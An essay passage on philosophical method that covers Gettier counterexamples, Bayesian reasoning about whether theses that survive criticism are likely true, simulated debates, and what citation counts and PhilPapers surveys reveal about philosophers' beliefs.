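In one case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. In the other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks Barcelona at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is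 driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith has good reasons for both conclusions, and both are true, but he is right only by luck.

Smith reasons from a falsehood each time, so an obvious repair was to add a fourth condition, that the belief must not rest on a false premise. Critics then looked for cases where a belief was true by luck but didn't rest on a false premise. Dutilh Novaes (2022) retells the best known in *Two Types of Refutation in Philosophical Argumentation*. Henry is driving through a county full of façades that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn and believes, correctly, that it is a barn. He hasn't inferred this from anything false, yet he would have been wrong about any of the façades.

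Robert Nozick proposed instead that knowledge requires, among other things, that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false. Henry fails this test because he would also have taken a façade for a barn. Saul Kripke replied with a version of the case in which the real barn is red and nobody in the county can build a red façade. If the building had not been a red barn, Henry would not have thought it was one. Nozick's condition therefore allows Henry to know that he is looking at a red barn without knowing that he is looking at a barn. Nozick had already accepted that people can fail to know something that obviously follows from what they know, so he could keep his theory, but many philosophers could not accept this result.

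Linda Zagzebski explained why philosophers kept finding counterexamples to definitions of knowledge that add a condition X to justified true belief. A critic can start with a case where someone's belief is justified and meets X but is false, then change the story so that the belief is true by luck. This method works for any X that a false belief can meet. Some philosophers concluded that nobody can define knowledge in simpler terms. Others began to study luck itself. Dutilh Novaes counts that as a real gain from the debate, though she regrets that the debate absorbed generations of epistemologists and relied on ever stranger stories.

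She compares these reactions with those in Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue about Euler's formula that vertices minus edges plus faces equals 2 for any solid with flat faces. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, which makes 4. One student gives up the formula. Another calls the hollow cube a monster that was never a proper polyhedron. Lakatos preferred to find the proof's hidden assumption that the counterexample violates and add it to the theorem as a condition. Dutilh Novaes thinks philosophers should sometimes dismiss counterexamples as monsters, since a theory of knowledge is supposed to be about human life and fake barns have little to do with it.

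### What has survived

Whether the theory of knowledge as justified true belief has survived depends on what one counts as survival. Few philosophers now defend the original definition, although McGinn, in *Is Knowledge True Justified Belief?*, argues that it can be a good theory without fitting every possible case. Gettier's argument against the definition has survived unusually well. The search for a better definition lasted for decades because philosophers replaced each refuted definition with another. Many epistemologists still think that knowledge requires justified true belief, even if it also requires something more.

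A conclusion can also outlive every argument that its supporters first gave for it. *A Paradigm of Philosophy* (Moulton 2003, first published in 1983) points out that defeating one argument often just prompts people to strengthen another for the same conclusion. The supporters of a view that has survived fifty years of criticism may therefore no longer give the same reasons for it or mean the same thing by it.

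### How much survival should change a reader's mind

Bayes' theorem shows what a reader needs to know. Let *p* be the probability of a thesis before anyone attacks it, *d* the chance that an attack exposes it if it is false, and *e* the chance that an attack wrongly sinks it if it is true. If the thesis survives *n* attacks, and these are independent given whether it is true, its probability is now

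*p*(1 − *e*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *e*)ⁿ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)ⁿ]

Suppose a thesis has a prior probability of 0.2 and survives five attacks, each with a 0.3 chance of defeating it if it is false. If the attacks never defeat a true thesis, its probability rises to 0.60. If each attack has a 0.2 chance of defeating a true thesis, the probability rises only to 0.33, because most true theses would also have been defeated by then. If each attack is as likely to defeat a true thesis as a false one, survival is no evidence that the thesis is true.

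If all five attacks repeat one idea, they count as one attack, and the probability rises only to 0.26 even if a true thesis always survives. Attacks from philosophers who learned the same standard objections as students may be closer to this case than to five independent attacks, and so may a batch of critiques written by one AI model.

The value of *d* depends on the defenders as well as the critics. If critics find the flaw in a false thesis 60 per cent of the time, but its defenders admit the flaw in only half of those cases, *d* is 0.3. Defenders who weigh evidence in favour of what they already believe will admit fewer flaws. If "still defended" is taken literally, one stubborn defender is enough for a thesis to survive.

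Revision weakens the evidence much further. If a programme's central idea is false, but its members can patch the theory after nine out of ten successful attacks, the programme survives each attack with probability 0.97 and all five with probability 0.86. Even if a true programme would certainly have survived, the reader's probability that the programme is true rises only from 0.2 to 0.23. The latest version of the theory may be much better than the original, but it was not tested by the attacks on earlier versions.

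The formula can't be applied separately to rival theories that have all survived. Suppose exactly one of five theories of free will is true, and each has a prior probability of 0.2. Each has survived five attacks, with the figures above and no false alarms. Applied to each theory separately, the formula would give all five a probability of 0.60, which is impossible because these would add up to 3. The five theories' survival is equally likely whichever one is true, so each probability should stay at 0.2. At least four false theories have also survived, which suggests that *d* was lower than the reader thought. Much of philosophy looks like this, and I don't see how survival alone could make one such rival more probable than another unless critics had attacked it harder or its defenders had made fewer concessions.

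### When the counterexample is wrong

Philosophers can reject a true thesis because of a case that seems to refute it but doesn't. In *What Good are Counterexamples?*, Weatherson (2003) thinks this happens more often than epistemologists suppose. He defines a counterexample as a possible case about which most people have an intuition that conflicts with the theory, so a theory can have counterexamples and still be true. Utilitarianism sometimes recommends acts that seem plainly wrong, such as punishing an innocent person, and moral philosophers count this against the theory without treating it as conclusive. Epistemologists, however, usually abandon a theory of knowledge after one clear counterexample.

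Weatherson gives examples of intuitions that misled people. Many people judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. For thousands of years, many found slavery morally acceptable. He also mentions Robert Cummins's argument that we can't calibrate intuitions. Galileo's contemporaries could check his telescope by pointing it at distant mountains on Earth and then walking up to them, but we have no similar way to check intuitions about knowledge. Ernest Sosa replied that we can't independently check perception as a whole either. Weatherson answers that we can at least check sight and touch against each other, whereas it is hard to see how to divide intuitions into kinds that we could compare in this way.

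Weatherson would judge a theory by how few strong intuitions it violates, whether its general consequences are acceptable, whether it picks out a theoretically important category, and how simple it is. People once counted whales as fish, and biologists were right to overrule them for the sake of a better classification. The theory that knowledge is justified true belief does badly on intuitions, but Weatherson thinks it seems to do better than its rivals on the other three criteria. He considers it possible, though perhaps not likely, that we should keep the theory and conclude that Smith, the man in Gettier's counterexamples, does know.

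If philosophers took this advice, they would abandon fewer true theories, but also fewer false ones. If they dismissed half of all successful attacks at random, *e* would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 and *d* from 0.3 to 0.15. The probability of the thesis in the earlier example would then be 0.25 after surviving five attacks, instead of 0.33. Tolerating counterexamples makes survival more informative only if philosophers can tell the misleading ones from the rest. A good explanation of why a false intuition seems true would help, but Ichikawa argues in *Explaining Away Intuitions* that many who attempt one underestimate how hard it is to give.

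Experiments can partly check whether an intuition is shared across cultures. In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that most of their East Asian and Indian participants thought the person in a Gettier case knows, while most Western participants disagreed. If that were right, philosophers might have rejected a definition of knowledge because of how people in one part of the world use the word "know". But later studies failed to replicate the result, according to the encyclopedia article *Edmund Gettier*. This makes it less likely that the intuition is local, though it can't rule out a mistake that nearly everyone makes, as happens when people judge how likely two things are to be true together.

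### Objections that nobody has made

How many objections a thesis has faced depends partly on chance. Some people who would have made good philosophers went into other professions, and some philosophers died young. Nathan Ballantyne argues that if such people had examined our best arguments, they would very likely have found objections that gave us reason to abandon some of our beliefs. *Is there a problem of counterfactual philosophers?* (Pigliucci 2012) describes a talk in which Ballantyne answered several replies, including that the missing philosophers would cancel each other out, since some would have defended our views. But if we expect both unknown objections and unknown answers to them, we should be uncertain which would be stronger, and that uncertainty gives us a reason to be less confident. Pigliucci's reaction was "so what?", because philosophers can only answer objections that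 real people raise.

The formula suggests that Ballantyne is right about only some readers. If critics never raise false alarms, the thesis in the example has a probability of 0.60 after surviving five attacks. Five more independent critics would have had about a one in three chance of exposing it as false, which would have lowered its probability to zero. If they had failed, its probability would have risen to 0.90. Weighted by their chances, these outcomes average 0.60, so a reader who has counted only the attacks that took place has no reason to lower their confidence because of the ones that didn't. A reader who treats survival as proof should be less confident.

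The missing critics matter more if they would have thought differently from the actual ones. A profession that recruits people with similar backgrounds may produce many objections that rest on few independent ideas, and its members will have trouble noticing this.

In a review of Ballantyne's *Knowing Our Limits*, Fantl (2020) argues that we can sometimes stay confident despite objections we can't answer, because our total evidence may outweigh them. For example, a person who sees a trick proof that 2 equals 1 can be sure that it contains an error without being able to find it, because everything else she knows counts against the conclusion. This argument is clearly right about arithmetic but less reassuring about free will, where much of a philosopher's total evidence consists of other contested arguments that absent critics might also have attacked.

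### How hard the attacks were

Moulton criticises what she calls the adversary method, in which philosophers evaluate a claim by exposing it to the strongest opposition they can find. The case for the method, as she presents it, is that a thesis that has survived severe criticism is more likely to be correct than one that has not, and that this is the best test available because nobody can determine with certainty which philosophy is good. She accepts the method as one among several but objects to its dominance.

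Several of her objections suggest that *d* is low for certain kinds of claim. Philosophers often end a paper with a sketch of a theory, a few examples that fit it and a promise that someone can work out the rest. Critics can't refute such a sketch, because its supporters treat every counterexample as a detail to deal with later. A precise theory that has survived a few objections therefore deserves more credit than a vague one that has survived many. Philosophers may also give up a theory that nobody has refuted. Moulton thinks supporters of sense-data theories, which hold that people directly perceive mental items and not physical objects, gave them up when they lost hope of working out the details.

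Debates also need common ground, so each side provisionally accepts much of what the other believes. If both sides share a false assumption, neither has any reason to attack it, and *d* for that assumption is close to zero however long they argue.

Moulton also complains that philosophers pay too much attention to extreme opponents, such as the sceptic who denies that anyone knows anything. A theory of knowledge built to withstand the sceptic may never face a critic who accepts that people know things but thinks the theory misdescribes how they know them.

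### Theories that survive at a price

David Lewis thought that philosophers hardly ever refute a theory conclusively, though he allowed that Gettier might have done so. In his view, philosophers can usually keep a theory despite objections if they accept its counterintuitive consequences, and argument shows what they would have to accept. Ballantyne (2013), in *Knockdown Arguments*, notes that this view seems at odds with how philosophers write, since they often present their conclusions as proved.

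Lewis applied this to his own work. He spent years defending Humean supervenience, roughly the thesis that everything about the world depends on the local qualities at each point of space and time, but he said he was upholding its tenability more than its truth. If any theory with a sufficiently clever defender remains tenable, readers learn almost nothing from its survival and should look at what the defender had to accept. Kripke's red barn showed that keeping Nozick's condition requires accepting more than it had seemed to, although it did not force anyone to abandon the condition.

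It is hard to compare how much different implications count against a theory, though. Nozick's theory implies that knowledge doesn't always extend to the obvious consequences of what we know. Two philosophers can agree about that and still disagree about whether to accept the theory, because one already doubted that knowledge always extends this way and the other thinks it undeniable.

### Convincing a neutral audience

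Peter van Inwagen proposed a test in which an ideal proponent presents an argument to ideal agnostics, who have no initial tendency to accept or reject its conclusion, and an ideal critic points out any weaknesses. The argument succeeds if, given unlimited time, the agnostics would come to believe the conclusion. The result does not depend on whether defenders give in.

Convincing the agnostics is harder than surviving objections, because the argument fails if they see no reason to accept a premise, even when the critic has not refuted it. It is still easier than converting an opponent, which van Inwagen considered too much to ask. *Evil and Philosophical Failure* quotes him doubting that any argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion could "turn a determined opponent of that conclusion, however rational," into a supporter.

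Van Inwagen knows of no argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion that passes even the easier test. He reasons that if a reasonably well-known argument could convert an ideal neutral audience, its conclusion would probably have wider support among philosophers than any substantive philosophical thesis has. That inference seems too quick, because real philosophers are seldom neutral and their careers and reputations are tied to their views. A good argument could therefore fail to convince many of them. Their disagreement is evidence that no such arguments exist, but the strength of that evidence depends on how readily they change their minds when they should.

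Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath object to the test itself. They argue that the idea of an ideal agnostic is incoherent when the argument is an absolute paradigm of a successful philosophical argument. Gettier's argument can illustrate this kind of difficulty. An ideally rational person who understands the definition and sees that Smith does not know cannot remain neutral about whether the definition is correct, and a person who fails to see that Smith does not know is arguably not ideal, so there may be no suitable audience for the argument. *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* (2017) defends van Inwagen against the objection. One possible answer is to let the agnostics be perfect reasoners who have not thought of the argument yet, but then the test's result depends on what else they are supposed to have thought about.

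Hanna (2015), in *Philosophical success*, rejects both van Inwagen's test and his pessimism, and proposes an alternative on which philosophical arguments can succeed. Some alternative seems necessary. If no argument for a substantive conclusion passes van Inwagen's test, a perfectly rational person who starts neutral will stay neutral, and everyone who holds a philosophical view must have got it from something other than a successful argument.

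In practice, nobody can assemble the ideal audience. The nearest equivalent would be to ask intelligent people without a prior view to read both sides, and count how many changed their minds. That would measure persuasion, but it would not show whether true conclusions are easier to argue for than false ones.

### Simulated debates

Gregor Betz studied that question with computer simulations in *Debate Dynamics: How Controversy Improves Our Beliefs* (2013). *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) extends his framework. Each debater accepts or rejects every proposition under discussion, and this set of opinions is the debater's position. With three propositions there are eight possible positions, exactly one of which is entirely true. An argument "*p*, therefore *q*" rules out every position that combines accepting *p* with rejecting *q*. A debater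 whose position is ruled out switches to a remaining position that requires changing the fewest opinions.

In the basic version, debaters use only arguments that rule out false positions. If they rule out all of them, both debaters end up at the truth, but they can move further from it on the way. For example, if *p*, *q* and *r* are all true and a debater accepts *p* and *r* but rejects *q*, the argument "*p*, therefore *q*" makes her position untenable. She can accept *q*, which makes her right about all three, or give up *p*, which leaves her right only about *r*. Either way she changes one opinion, and she can't tell from the argument which change is better.

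How well the debaters do depends on which arguments they choose. Handfield and colleagues call a strategy bold if every argument starts from what one of the debaters believes and leads to something that same debater rejects, which forces that debater to change position. Pairs with at least one bold debater generally came closest to the truth. Pairs did much worse when both debaters used only arguments that were guaranteed to leave at least one of them with no need to change position.

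Philosophers have obvious reasons to avoid arguing against themselves, and the debaters in the model are similarly reluctant. Each wants true beliefs but dislikes changing her mind. If she cares little enough about truth, her best choice is to refuse to debate, and two debaters who both refuse stay right about half of the propositions on average. Debaters who care more argue, but in longer debates one often leaves the disruptive arguments to the other. Within a certain range, caring more about truth even makes the pair less accurate, because each debater then mixes her strategies in a way that helps the other less.

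Errors change the results more than anything else. If debaters accept an argument that wrongly removes the true position, the model has no way to restore it, and later arguments may take them further from it. If one accepted argument in twenty did this, the true position would have a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty arguments. In long debates with errors, pairs that reached a stalemate could therefore do better than bold pairs that argued until only one position was left. A high *e* in the survival formula reflects the same problem, although real philosophers can revive a view their predecessors wrongly abandoned.

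The model also assumes that the propositions are logically independent, that there are only two debaters, and that a refuted position stays refuted. The assumption most favourable to philosophy is that debaters recognise which inferences to accept. Philosophers can usually do this when an inference is a matter of logic, but much less reliably when it depends on whether a strange case counts as knowledge.

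### What objections find and why disagreement remains

Critics are good at finding invalid steps. Suppose a trained reader notices an invalid step in a short argument 90 per cent of the time and wrongly reports one 1 per cent of the time. If three such readers independently find nothing wrong, that result is about 970 times as likely if the argument is valid as if it is invalid. Now suppose an attack on a disputed premise gets it abandoned 10 per cent of the time when it is false and 8 per cent of the time when it is true. Surviving three attacks is then only about 1.07 times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. These figures are invented, but a gap in this direction seems realistic, because philosophers share standards for checking logic and have no comparable standards for checking premises.

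Critics are good at exposing contradictions within a theory and thinking of cases its author overlooked. Before 1963, few epistemologists had considered that a justified belief might be true by luck. Now any theory of knowledge has to account for that possibility or explain why it doesn't matter, which is an improvement whichever theory is correct.

None of this has to bring philosophers' opinions closer together. In the terms of the simulation, Gettier's argument rules out only one combination of opinions: that knowledge is justified true belief, that Smith has a justified true belief, and that Smith does not know. Most philosophers gave up the definition. Some wanted a stricter notion of justification, on which Smith's belief isn't justified. Weatherson would consider saying that Smith knows. All three responses are consistent, and the argument doesn't favour any of them without a further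 view about which opinion is least secure.

A successful refutation also leaves much open about what to believe instead. Moulton's example is Judith Thomson's defence of abortion, in which Thomson asks readers to imagine waking up connected to a violinist who will die unless they stay connected for nine months. If they may disconnect themselves, the fact that a fetus is a person isn't enough to show that abortion is wrong. Moulton admires the argument but points out that it doesn't settle whether abortion is wrong, which may depend on many things the violinist case leaves out.

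Rival schools can each improve by removing their own errors. Pigliucci thinks John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism was more defensible than Jeremy Bentham's, and that later consequentialists have improved on Mill, but he still prefers virtue ethics. Van Inwagen suspects that if most philosophers agree on any philosophical thesis, it is a negative one. Plato's *Theaetetus* also reaches a negative result. Socrates and Theaetetus reject three definitions of knowledge, the last of which is true belief with an account, and do not propose a fourth.

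## What citations measure in philosophy

Philosophers cite the theories they attack as well as the ones they defend. A theory that provokes many objections therefore gets many citations, whether or not the objections succeed. How well a citation count measures a work's merits depends on why people cite the work.

### Why philosophers cite

A paper on free will might cite five works. The author takes a distinction from the first because her argument needs it. She spends three pages trying to refute the second. She mentions the third to show which kind of compatibilist she is, the fourth because a referee asked her to, and the fifth because papers on free will nearly always mention it. A citation database counts all five equally. Only the first citation implies that she thinks the cited work got something right, and she may accept nothing in that work beyond the distinction.

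Healy (2013), in *A Co-Citation Network for Philosophy*, studied about 2,200 articles that four prestigious journals published over twenty years. They contained about 34,000 references, or 15 each, which is few compared with other fields. Healy, a sociologist, thinks philosophers seldom cite work merely to signal affiliation, so their citations are a good guide to what they are discussing. Citations may be a less reliable guide now. Schwitzgebel, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *The Insularity of Anglophone Philosophy*, coded the references of 93 research articles from twelve elite journals, mostly from single issues in 2016. These articles averaged 38 references each. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, but authors have a good reason to cite more, because some referees reject papers for ignoring existing work.

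A citation is weakest as evidence of the citing author's opinion when the cited work is very famous. Healy's *Lewis and the Women* (2013) attributes this to authors having to either discuss such a work or explain why they needn't: "Either way, you have to cite it."

Some authors also cite work for claims it doesn't make. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's *Citation Rates by Academic Field* (2022), Katie Plaisance reported that some philosophers of science her team interviewed about their influence had seen their work cited in ways that went completely against its content. They could also point to many cases of influence that never led to a citation.

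### Famous errors

Schwitzgebel's *The 253 Most Cited Works in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* counts how many of the encyclopedia's main entries cite each work published since 1900. In the 2025 results, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* comes first with 127 entries. A. J. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* has 41, and Gettier's paper on knowledge has 21.

Ayer's book, published in 1936, argued that a statement about the world has meaning only if experience could count for or against it, which would make most metaphysics and theology nonsense. When an interviewer later asked Ayer about its defects, he answered that "nearly all of it was false". Gettier's paper is among the clearest successes in modern philosophy, yet only half as many entries cite it. (Even Gettier did not convince everyone. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a 2020 survey of philosophers, 24 per cent of the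 1,025 who answered the question accepted or leaned towards the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief.)

Ayer may have been too hard on himself. *Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic* (1986) disputes his verdict and notes that he still believed in the same general approach. On this account, the book's real fault was that it presented the issues too simply and aggressively, which also made it famous. A more careful book might have been cited less, even if it had fewer mistakes.

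David Lewis's *On the Plurality of Worlds* is a clearer example of a work that philosophers cite without believing its thesis. Lewis held that there are countless other worlds and that they are concrete objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Possibilism and Lewisian Possibilism* explains. Seventy entries in the encyclopedia cite the book. It also received 131 citations in Healy's four journals between 1993 and 2013, second only to Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, which had 180. Yet fewer than 5 per cent of the 1,063 philosophers who answered PhilPeople's question about possible worlds accepted or leaned towards the view that such worlds are concrete.

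The second most-cited work in four leading journals defends a thesis about possible worlds that most of these philosophers reject. They could be wrong, in which case the profession has cited a true thesis for decades without coming to believe it. The citation count would be about the same either way. Frank Jackson's paper presenting the knowledge argument has 28 citing entries, but he later rejected the argument, and the count doesn't show whether the people citing the paper accept the argument or agree with his later view.

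A high citation count could even be weak evidence against a thesis, because surprising claims attract more discussion than obvious ones and are probably false more often. The count is a better measure of how useful a work has been, since a false theory can supply concepts, problems and good objections to its rivals.

### How often philosophers cite each other

Published figures for the share of philosophy that goes uncited range from 3 per cent to more than half. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophy Has High Rate of Uncited Publications*, an analysis of Scopus, a large database of mostly journal articles, found that 52.2 per cent of all philosophy published in 2012 was uncited. For articles and reviews, the figure was 49.1 per cent.

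Schwitzgebel suspected that such figures include book reviews and obscure journals. For *How Often Are Philosophy Articles Actually Cited?* (2022), he randomly selected 15 full-length articles from 2012 from each of six general philosophy journals and checked their Google Scholar citations ten years later. Only 3 of the 90 had no citations, and the median was 20. *Gender and citation in four general interest philosophy journals 1993 2013* (Healy, 2015) found lower citation counts for about 2,100 articles in more prestigious journals. Almost a fifth had no citations, and just over half had five or fewer. An article needed 25 citations to be in the top 10% and 75 to be in the top 1%. But Healy used Web of Science, which leaves out citations in books and many journals, and some of the articles had only just appeared.

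The claim that half of all papers go uncited therefore seems wrong for established general journals. In *Myth busted*, Harzing attributes the wider belief that most academic research goes uncited to poor referencing.

Philosophers get far fewer citations than scientists. Schwitzgebel ranked 131 fields by the total citations of their 25th most-cited researcher, and philosophy came 126th. The 25th most-cited philosopher had 3,600 citations, while the 25th most-cited developmental biologist had 142,418. Philosophers write more books, which the databases count badly, and they rarely co-author. Kripke is missing from the top 100 philosophers in the same data, presumably because his influence came through books, and Daniel Dennett is classified under artificial intelligence and image processing. Schwitzgebel himself is 66th, one place above Thomas Nagel. In Schwitzgebel's encyclopedia counts, which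 he considers more plausible, Nagel is 11th and Schwitzgebel 251st.

The encyclopedia's ranking counts a work only once per entry, so it favours works that matter to many topics. Rawls's book leads Kripke's by 127 to 92 in the encyclopedia but trails it by 53 to 180 in Healy's journals. Counting by author, as Schwitzgebel did in *The 376 Most-Cited Contemporary Authors in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2024), probably favours people who had a moderate influence on many fields over people who transformed one. Robeyns (2019), in *What to do about gender and geo/linguistic bias in academic citations?*, quotes a commenter's guess that the counts also favour recent authors and the entry writers' teachers.

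### Who cites whom

Healy also mapped which works philosophers discuss together, linking two works if the same article cites both. To keep the map readable, Healy included only the roughly 520 works with at least ten citations in the four journals, and used an algorithm to sort them into clusters. The books by Kripke and Lewis are at the centre. Epistemology forms a large separate group, and ethics and political philosophy are disconnected from the main group at this level of detail. Lewis wrote 6.3 per cent of the works on the corrected list, and all women together wrote 3.6 per cent.

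The map shows which topics philosophers write about but not which sides they take. One small cluster contains both Harry Frankfurt, whose best-known paper on free will helps compatibilists, and Peter van Inwagen, who argues against compatibilism. Philosophers cite the two together because they disagree. Eugenio Petrovich, who also uses citations to study analytic philosophy, says in *Forms, Patterns, Structures* that the method describes the history of philosophy at the level of documents, not ideas.

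Citations also reveal who is missing from the discussion. In the sample that Schwitzgebel, Huang and colleagues coded, 97 per cent of the 3,556 references were to works originally written in English:

| Cited work first published | References | Originally in English |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1850 | 63 | 19% |
| 1850–1945 | 91 | 67% |
| 1946–1999 | 1,236 | 99% |
| 2000–2016 | 2,166 | all but one |

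Nearly three quarters of the articles cited nothing first written in a language other than English. Elite journals in Chinese and Spanish cite work from a range of languages. The study leaves open whether English-language work is better, but quality alone is a poor explanation for these numbers. Suppose that only a tenth of the philosophy published since 2000 was in other languages, a cautious guess given that about 27 per cent of the journals in one large database are non-anglophone. A work in English would then be about 240 times as likely as a work in another language to appear in these reference lists. It is much more plausible that the people writing these articles never read the work in other languages.

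A low citation count can therefore mean that the people who might have cited a work had no practical way to find or read it.

### Two papers and an urn

Readers often find papers through the bibliographies of other papers, so papers with more citations tend to gain more. This cumulative advantage can give two equally good papers different citation counts. An urn with one red ball and one blue ball can represent two such papers that start with one citation each. Each new citation corresponds to drawing a ball at random, then returning it with another of the same colour. A paper's chance of getting the next citation therefore equals its share of the citations so far.

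The first draw is fair. If red wins it, red has two balls out of three and wins the second draw with probability 2/3. Red therefore wins both draws with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Blue wins both with the same probability, which leaves 1/3 for one each. In general, any particular sequence in which red wins *k* of the first *n* draws has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives

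P(red wins *k* of *n* draws) = 1/(*n* + 1), for every *k* from 0 to *n*

So after 100 new citations, a split of 100 to 0 is as likely as 50 to 50. In the long run red's share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Half the time it ends below a quarter or above three quarters, so one paper has at least three times as many citations as the other. One time in five, the ratio is at least nine to one.

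The early draws matter most. If both papers start with ten citations instead of one, the chance that either ends with at least three times the other's total falls from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent.

If the papers instead differ in quality, and the better one starts with two citations and the other with one, the weaker paper still finishes ahead a quarter of the time. A citation lead is then evidence of higher quality with a likelihood ratio of 3, even if the two papers have thousands of citations between them, and a model trained on such pairs would be trained partly on luck. If 100 authors chose independently, each with a two-thirds chance of citing the better paper, the better paper would be ahead more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

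Real authors presumably fall between these extremes, because they follow bibliographies but also read what they find. Heesen (2016) notes in *Academic superstars* that models of this kind reproduce the actual distribution of citations rather well. But these models leave out the content of papers, so they can explain how differences in citations grow but not how they begin.

### Competent or lucky

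In Heesen's model, academics have time to read only a limited number of papers. They prefer one paper to another if it is at least as good on every quality they care about and better on at least one. Attention then grows much faster than merit. If readers in a large community care about two qualities, and papers exist with every combination of scores, a paper that scores 5 on both gets, on average, at least 16 times as many readers as one that scores 1 on both. A huge gap in attention therefore doesn't prove favouritism, and studies that assume attention rises linearly with competence may find bias where there is none.

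The model doesn't show whether the stars are competent. Heesen calls stars competent if their good past work predicts good future work, and lucky if it doesn't. In a simpler model, each scientist runs a fixed number of experiments, and only those whose experiments all succeed become stars. Suppose there are five experiments, and each succeeds 60 per cent of the time for an average scientist and 80 per cent for a good one. A good scientist is then about 4.2 times as likely as an average one to become a star. If a fifth of all scientists are good, about half of the stars are good, but if only one in a hundred is good, the share falls to about 4 per cent. Heesen proves that this share can be arbitrarily low if good scientists are rare enough.

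Stardom is better evidence of quality when it rests on a longer record. With twenty experiments and the same success rates, a good scientist is about 315 times as likely as other scientists to become a star, and about three quarters of the stars would be good even if only one scientist in a hundred were. These figures hold only if each success is independent of the last, but a philosopher whose first paper becomes famous will find it easier to get attention for the second.

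In Heesen's model, the famous work of a scientist who became a star through luck is still good, because its experiments succeeded. Citations can therefore still be a fair guide to the paper that earned them, even though luck makes the author's fame a poor guide to their next paper.

Heesen thinks we can't measure the role of luck by comparing the next papers of stars and unknowns. Only other academics can judge the papers, and they give a star more credit than an unknown for work of the same value (the Matthew effect). That seems too pessimistic for philosophy, where many referees don't know whose paper they are reading. A triple-anonymous journal could check whether its referees prefer submissions by much-cited authors. A preference would be hard to interpret, because referees would recognise some of the authors and may share the stars' tastes. If they showed no preference, that would be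 strong evidence against the view that stars are cited more because they are more competent.

Cumulative advantage can also make questionable research practices worthwhile over a career even when they aren't worth the risk for a single publication, as Heesen (2024) shows in *Cumulative Advantage and the Incentive to Commit Fraud in Science*. In Heesen's model, the most successful academics are the most likely to have benefited from fraud. Philosophers rarely have data to fake, but they can exaggerate how new or decisive an argument is, and they would benefit from the early attention in the same way.

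### What later readers can correct

Citations have some advantages over referees' reports. Two or three referees read a manuscript before anyone has tried to build on it, while philosophers who cite the paper later have seen the replies and may have tried to use its ideas themselves. Citations also accumulate for years. Schwitzgebel checked a few of the 2012 articles and found that about half of their citations dated from 2018 or later, with no substantial decline by the tenth year.

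These later readers can disagree with a journal's decision. Jason Stanley's *Knowledge and Practical Interests*, which grew out of a rejected paper, had 26 citations in Healy's four journals by 2013, one more than Gettier's paper received there over the same twenty years.

Journal prestige also only partly explains which articles authors cite. The two elite journals in Schwitzgebel's sample had a median of 36 citations per article, the two mid-ranked journals 8, and the two unranked journals 12. With 30 articles in each group, the difference between 8 and 12 may be chance, but many philosophers clearly read and cite the unranked journals. Articles in *The Philosophical Review*, one of the elite pair, received three times the average citations of those in the unranked journals, a smaller gap than its selectivity might lead one to expect.

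Even that threefold advantage may not reflect better papers. In the urn model, a paper's expected share of citations always equals its starting share. A journal could therefore permanently triple its papers' expected citations just by tripling the early attention they receive.

### Separating usefulness from prestige

Agreement between rankings is weak evidence that citations measure quality, because the rankings would also agree if they all measured fame. Daily Nous' *Comparing Three (No, Four) Top 20 Lists in Philosophy* reports that a poll on the most important recent anglophone philosophers produced nearly the same top five as the encyclopedia counts, and that departments whose members the encyclopedia often cites tend to have good reputations.

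Rejected papers would be more informative. Suppose an elite journal recorded which papers it narrowly accepted and which it narrowly rejected. The two groups should be similar in quality, so if the accepted papers later received three times as many citations, most of the difference would be due to the journal's name and readership. If the rejected papers were cited as often after appearing elsewhere, citing authors would seem to be responding to content. A few famous rejections can't replace this comparison, because people forget the papers that deserved rejection. The journal would also have to track rejected papers that their authors abandoned.

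Another test is to compare citations for people who had the same idea independently. If a famous philosopher and an unknown one published the same argument in the same year, the difference in their citations would mostly measure reputation. Robert Merton used simultaneous discoveries this way when he described the Matthew effect in science. But philosophical arguments seldom match closely enough for a large study, and the famous author may have explained the argument better.

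If rival schools adopted part of a theory, that would be good evidence of its usefulness. For example, a philosopher who thinks knowledge requires reliable belief and one who thinks it requires good reasons can both use Gettier's cases to test their theories, and neither has to do so out of loyalty to a school. But opponents also have good reason to cite a prominent theory in order to attack it, so a count of rival schools' citations would mostly measure prominence. Finding the cases of adoption requires reading the text around each citation, which citation counts leave out.

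Philosophers who write in other languages cite a good deal of English-language work, but their citations may reflect the same prestige rather than the independent judgment of outsiders. Schwitzgebel, Huang and colleagues point out that in at least some countries these philosophers' careers partly depend on publishing in elite anglophone journals, whose editorial boards are 96 per cent based in English-speaking countries. Prestige would less easily explain citations of other-language work in English-language articles, but the 2016 sample contained only one such citation to a work from this century.

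## Shifts in professional opinion and whether they track truth

Philosophers can cite a book for decades without agreeing with it, so anyone who wants to know what they believe has to ask them. The best record of their answers is a pair of surveys that PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, ran in 2009 and 2020.

### Who answered and what they agreed on

Bourget and Chalmers (2014), in *What do philosophers believe?*, report the results of the first survey. They invited all 1,972 regular faculty members at 99 leading departments, most of them in English-speaking countries, to answer 30 multiple-choice questions. Of those invited, 931 (47 per cent) responded. Respondents could accept or lean towards one of the listed positions, or choose an "other" answer such as "agnostic".

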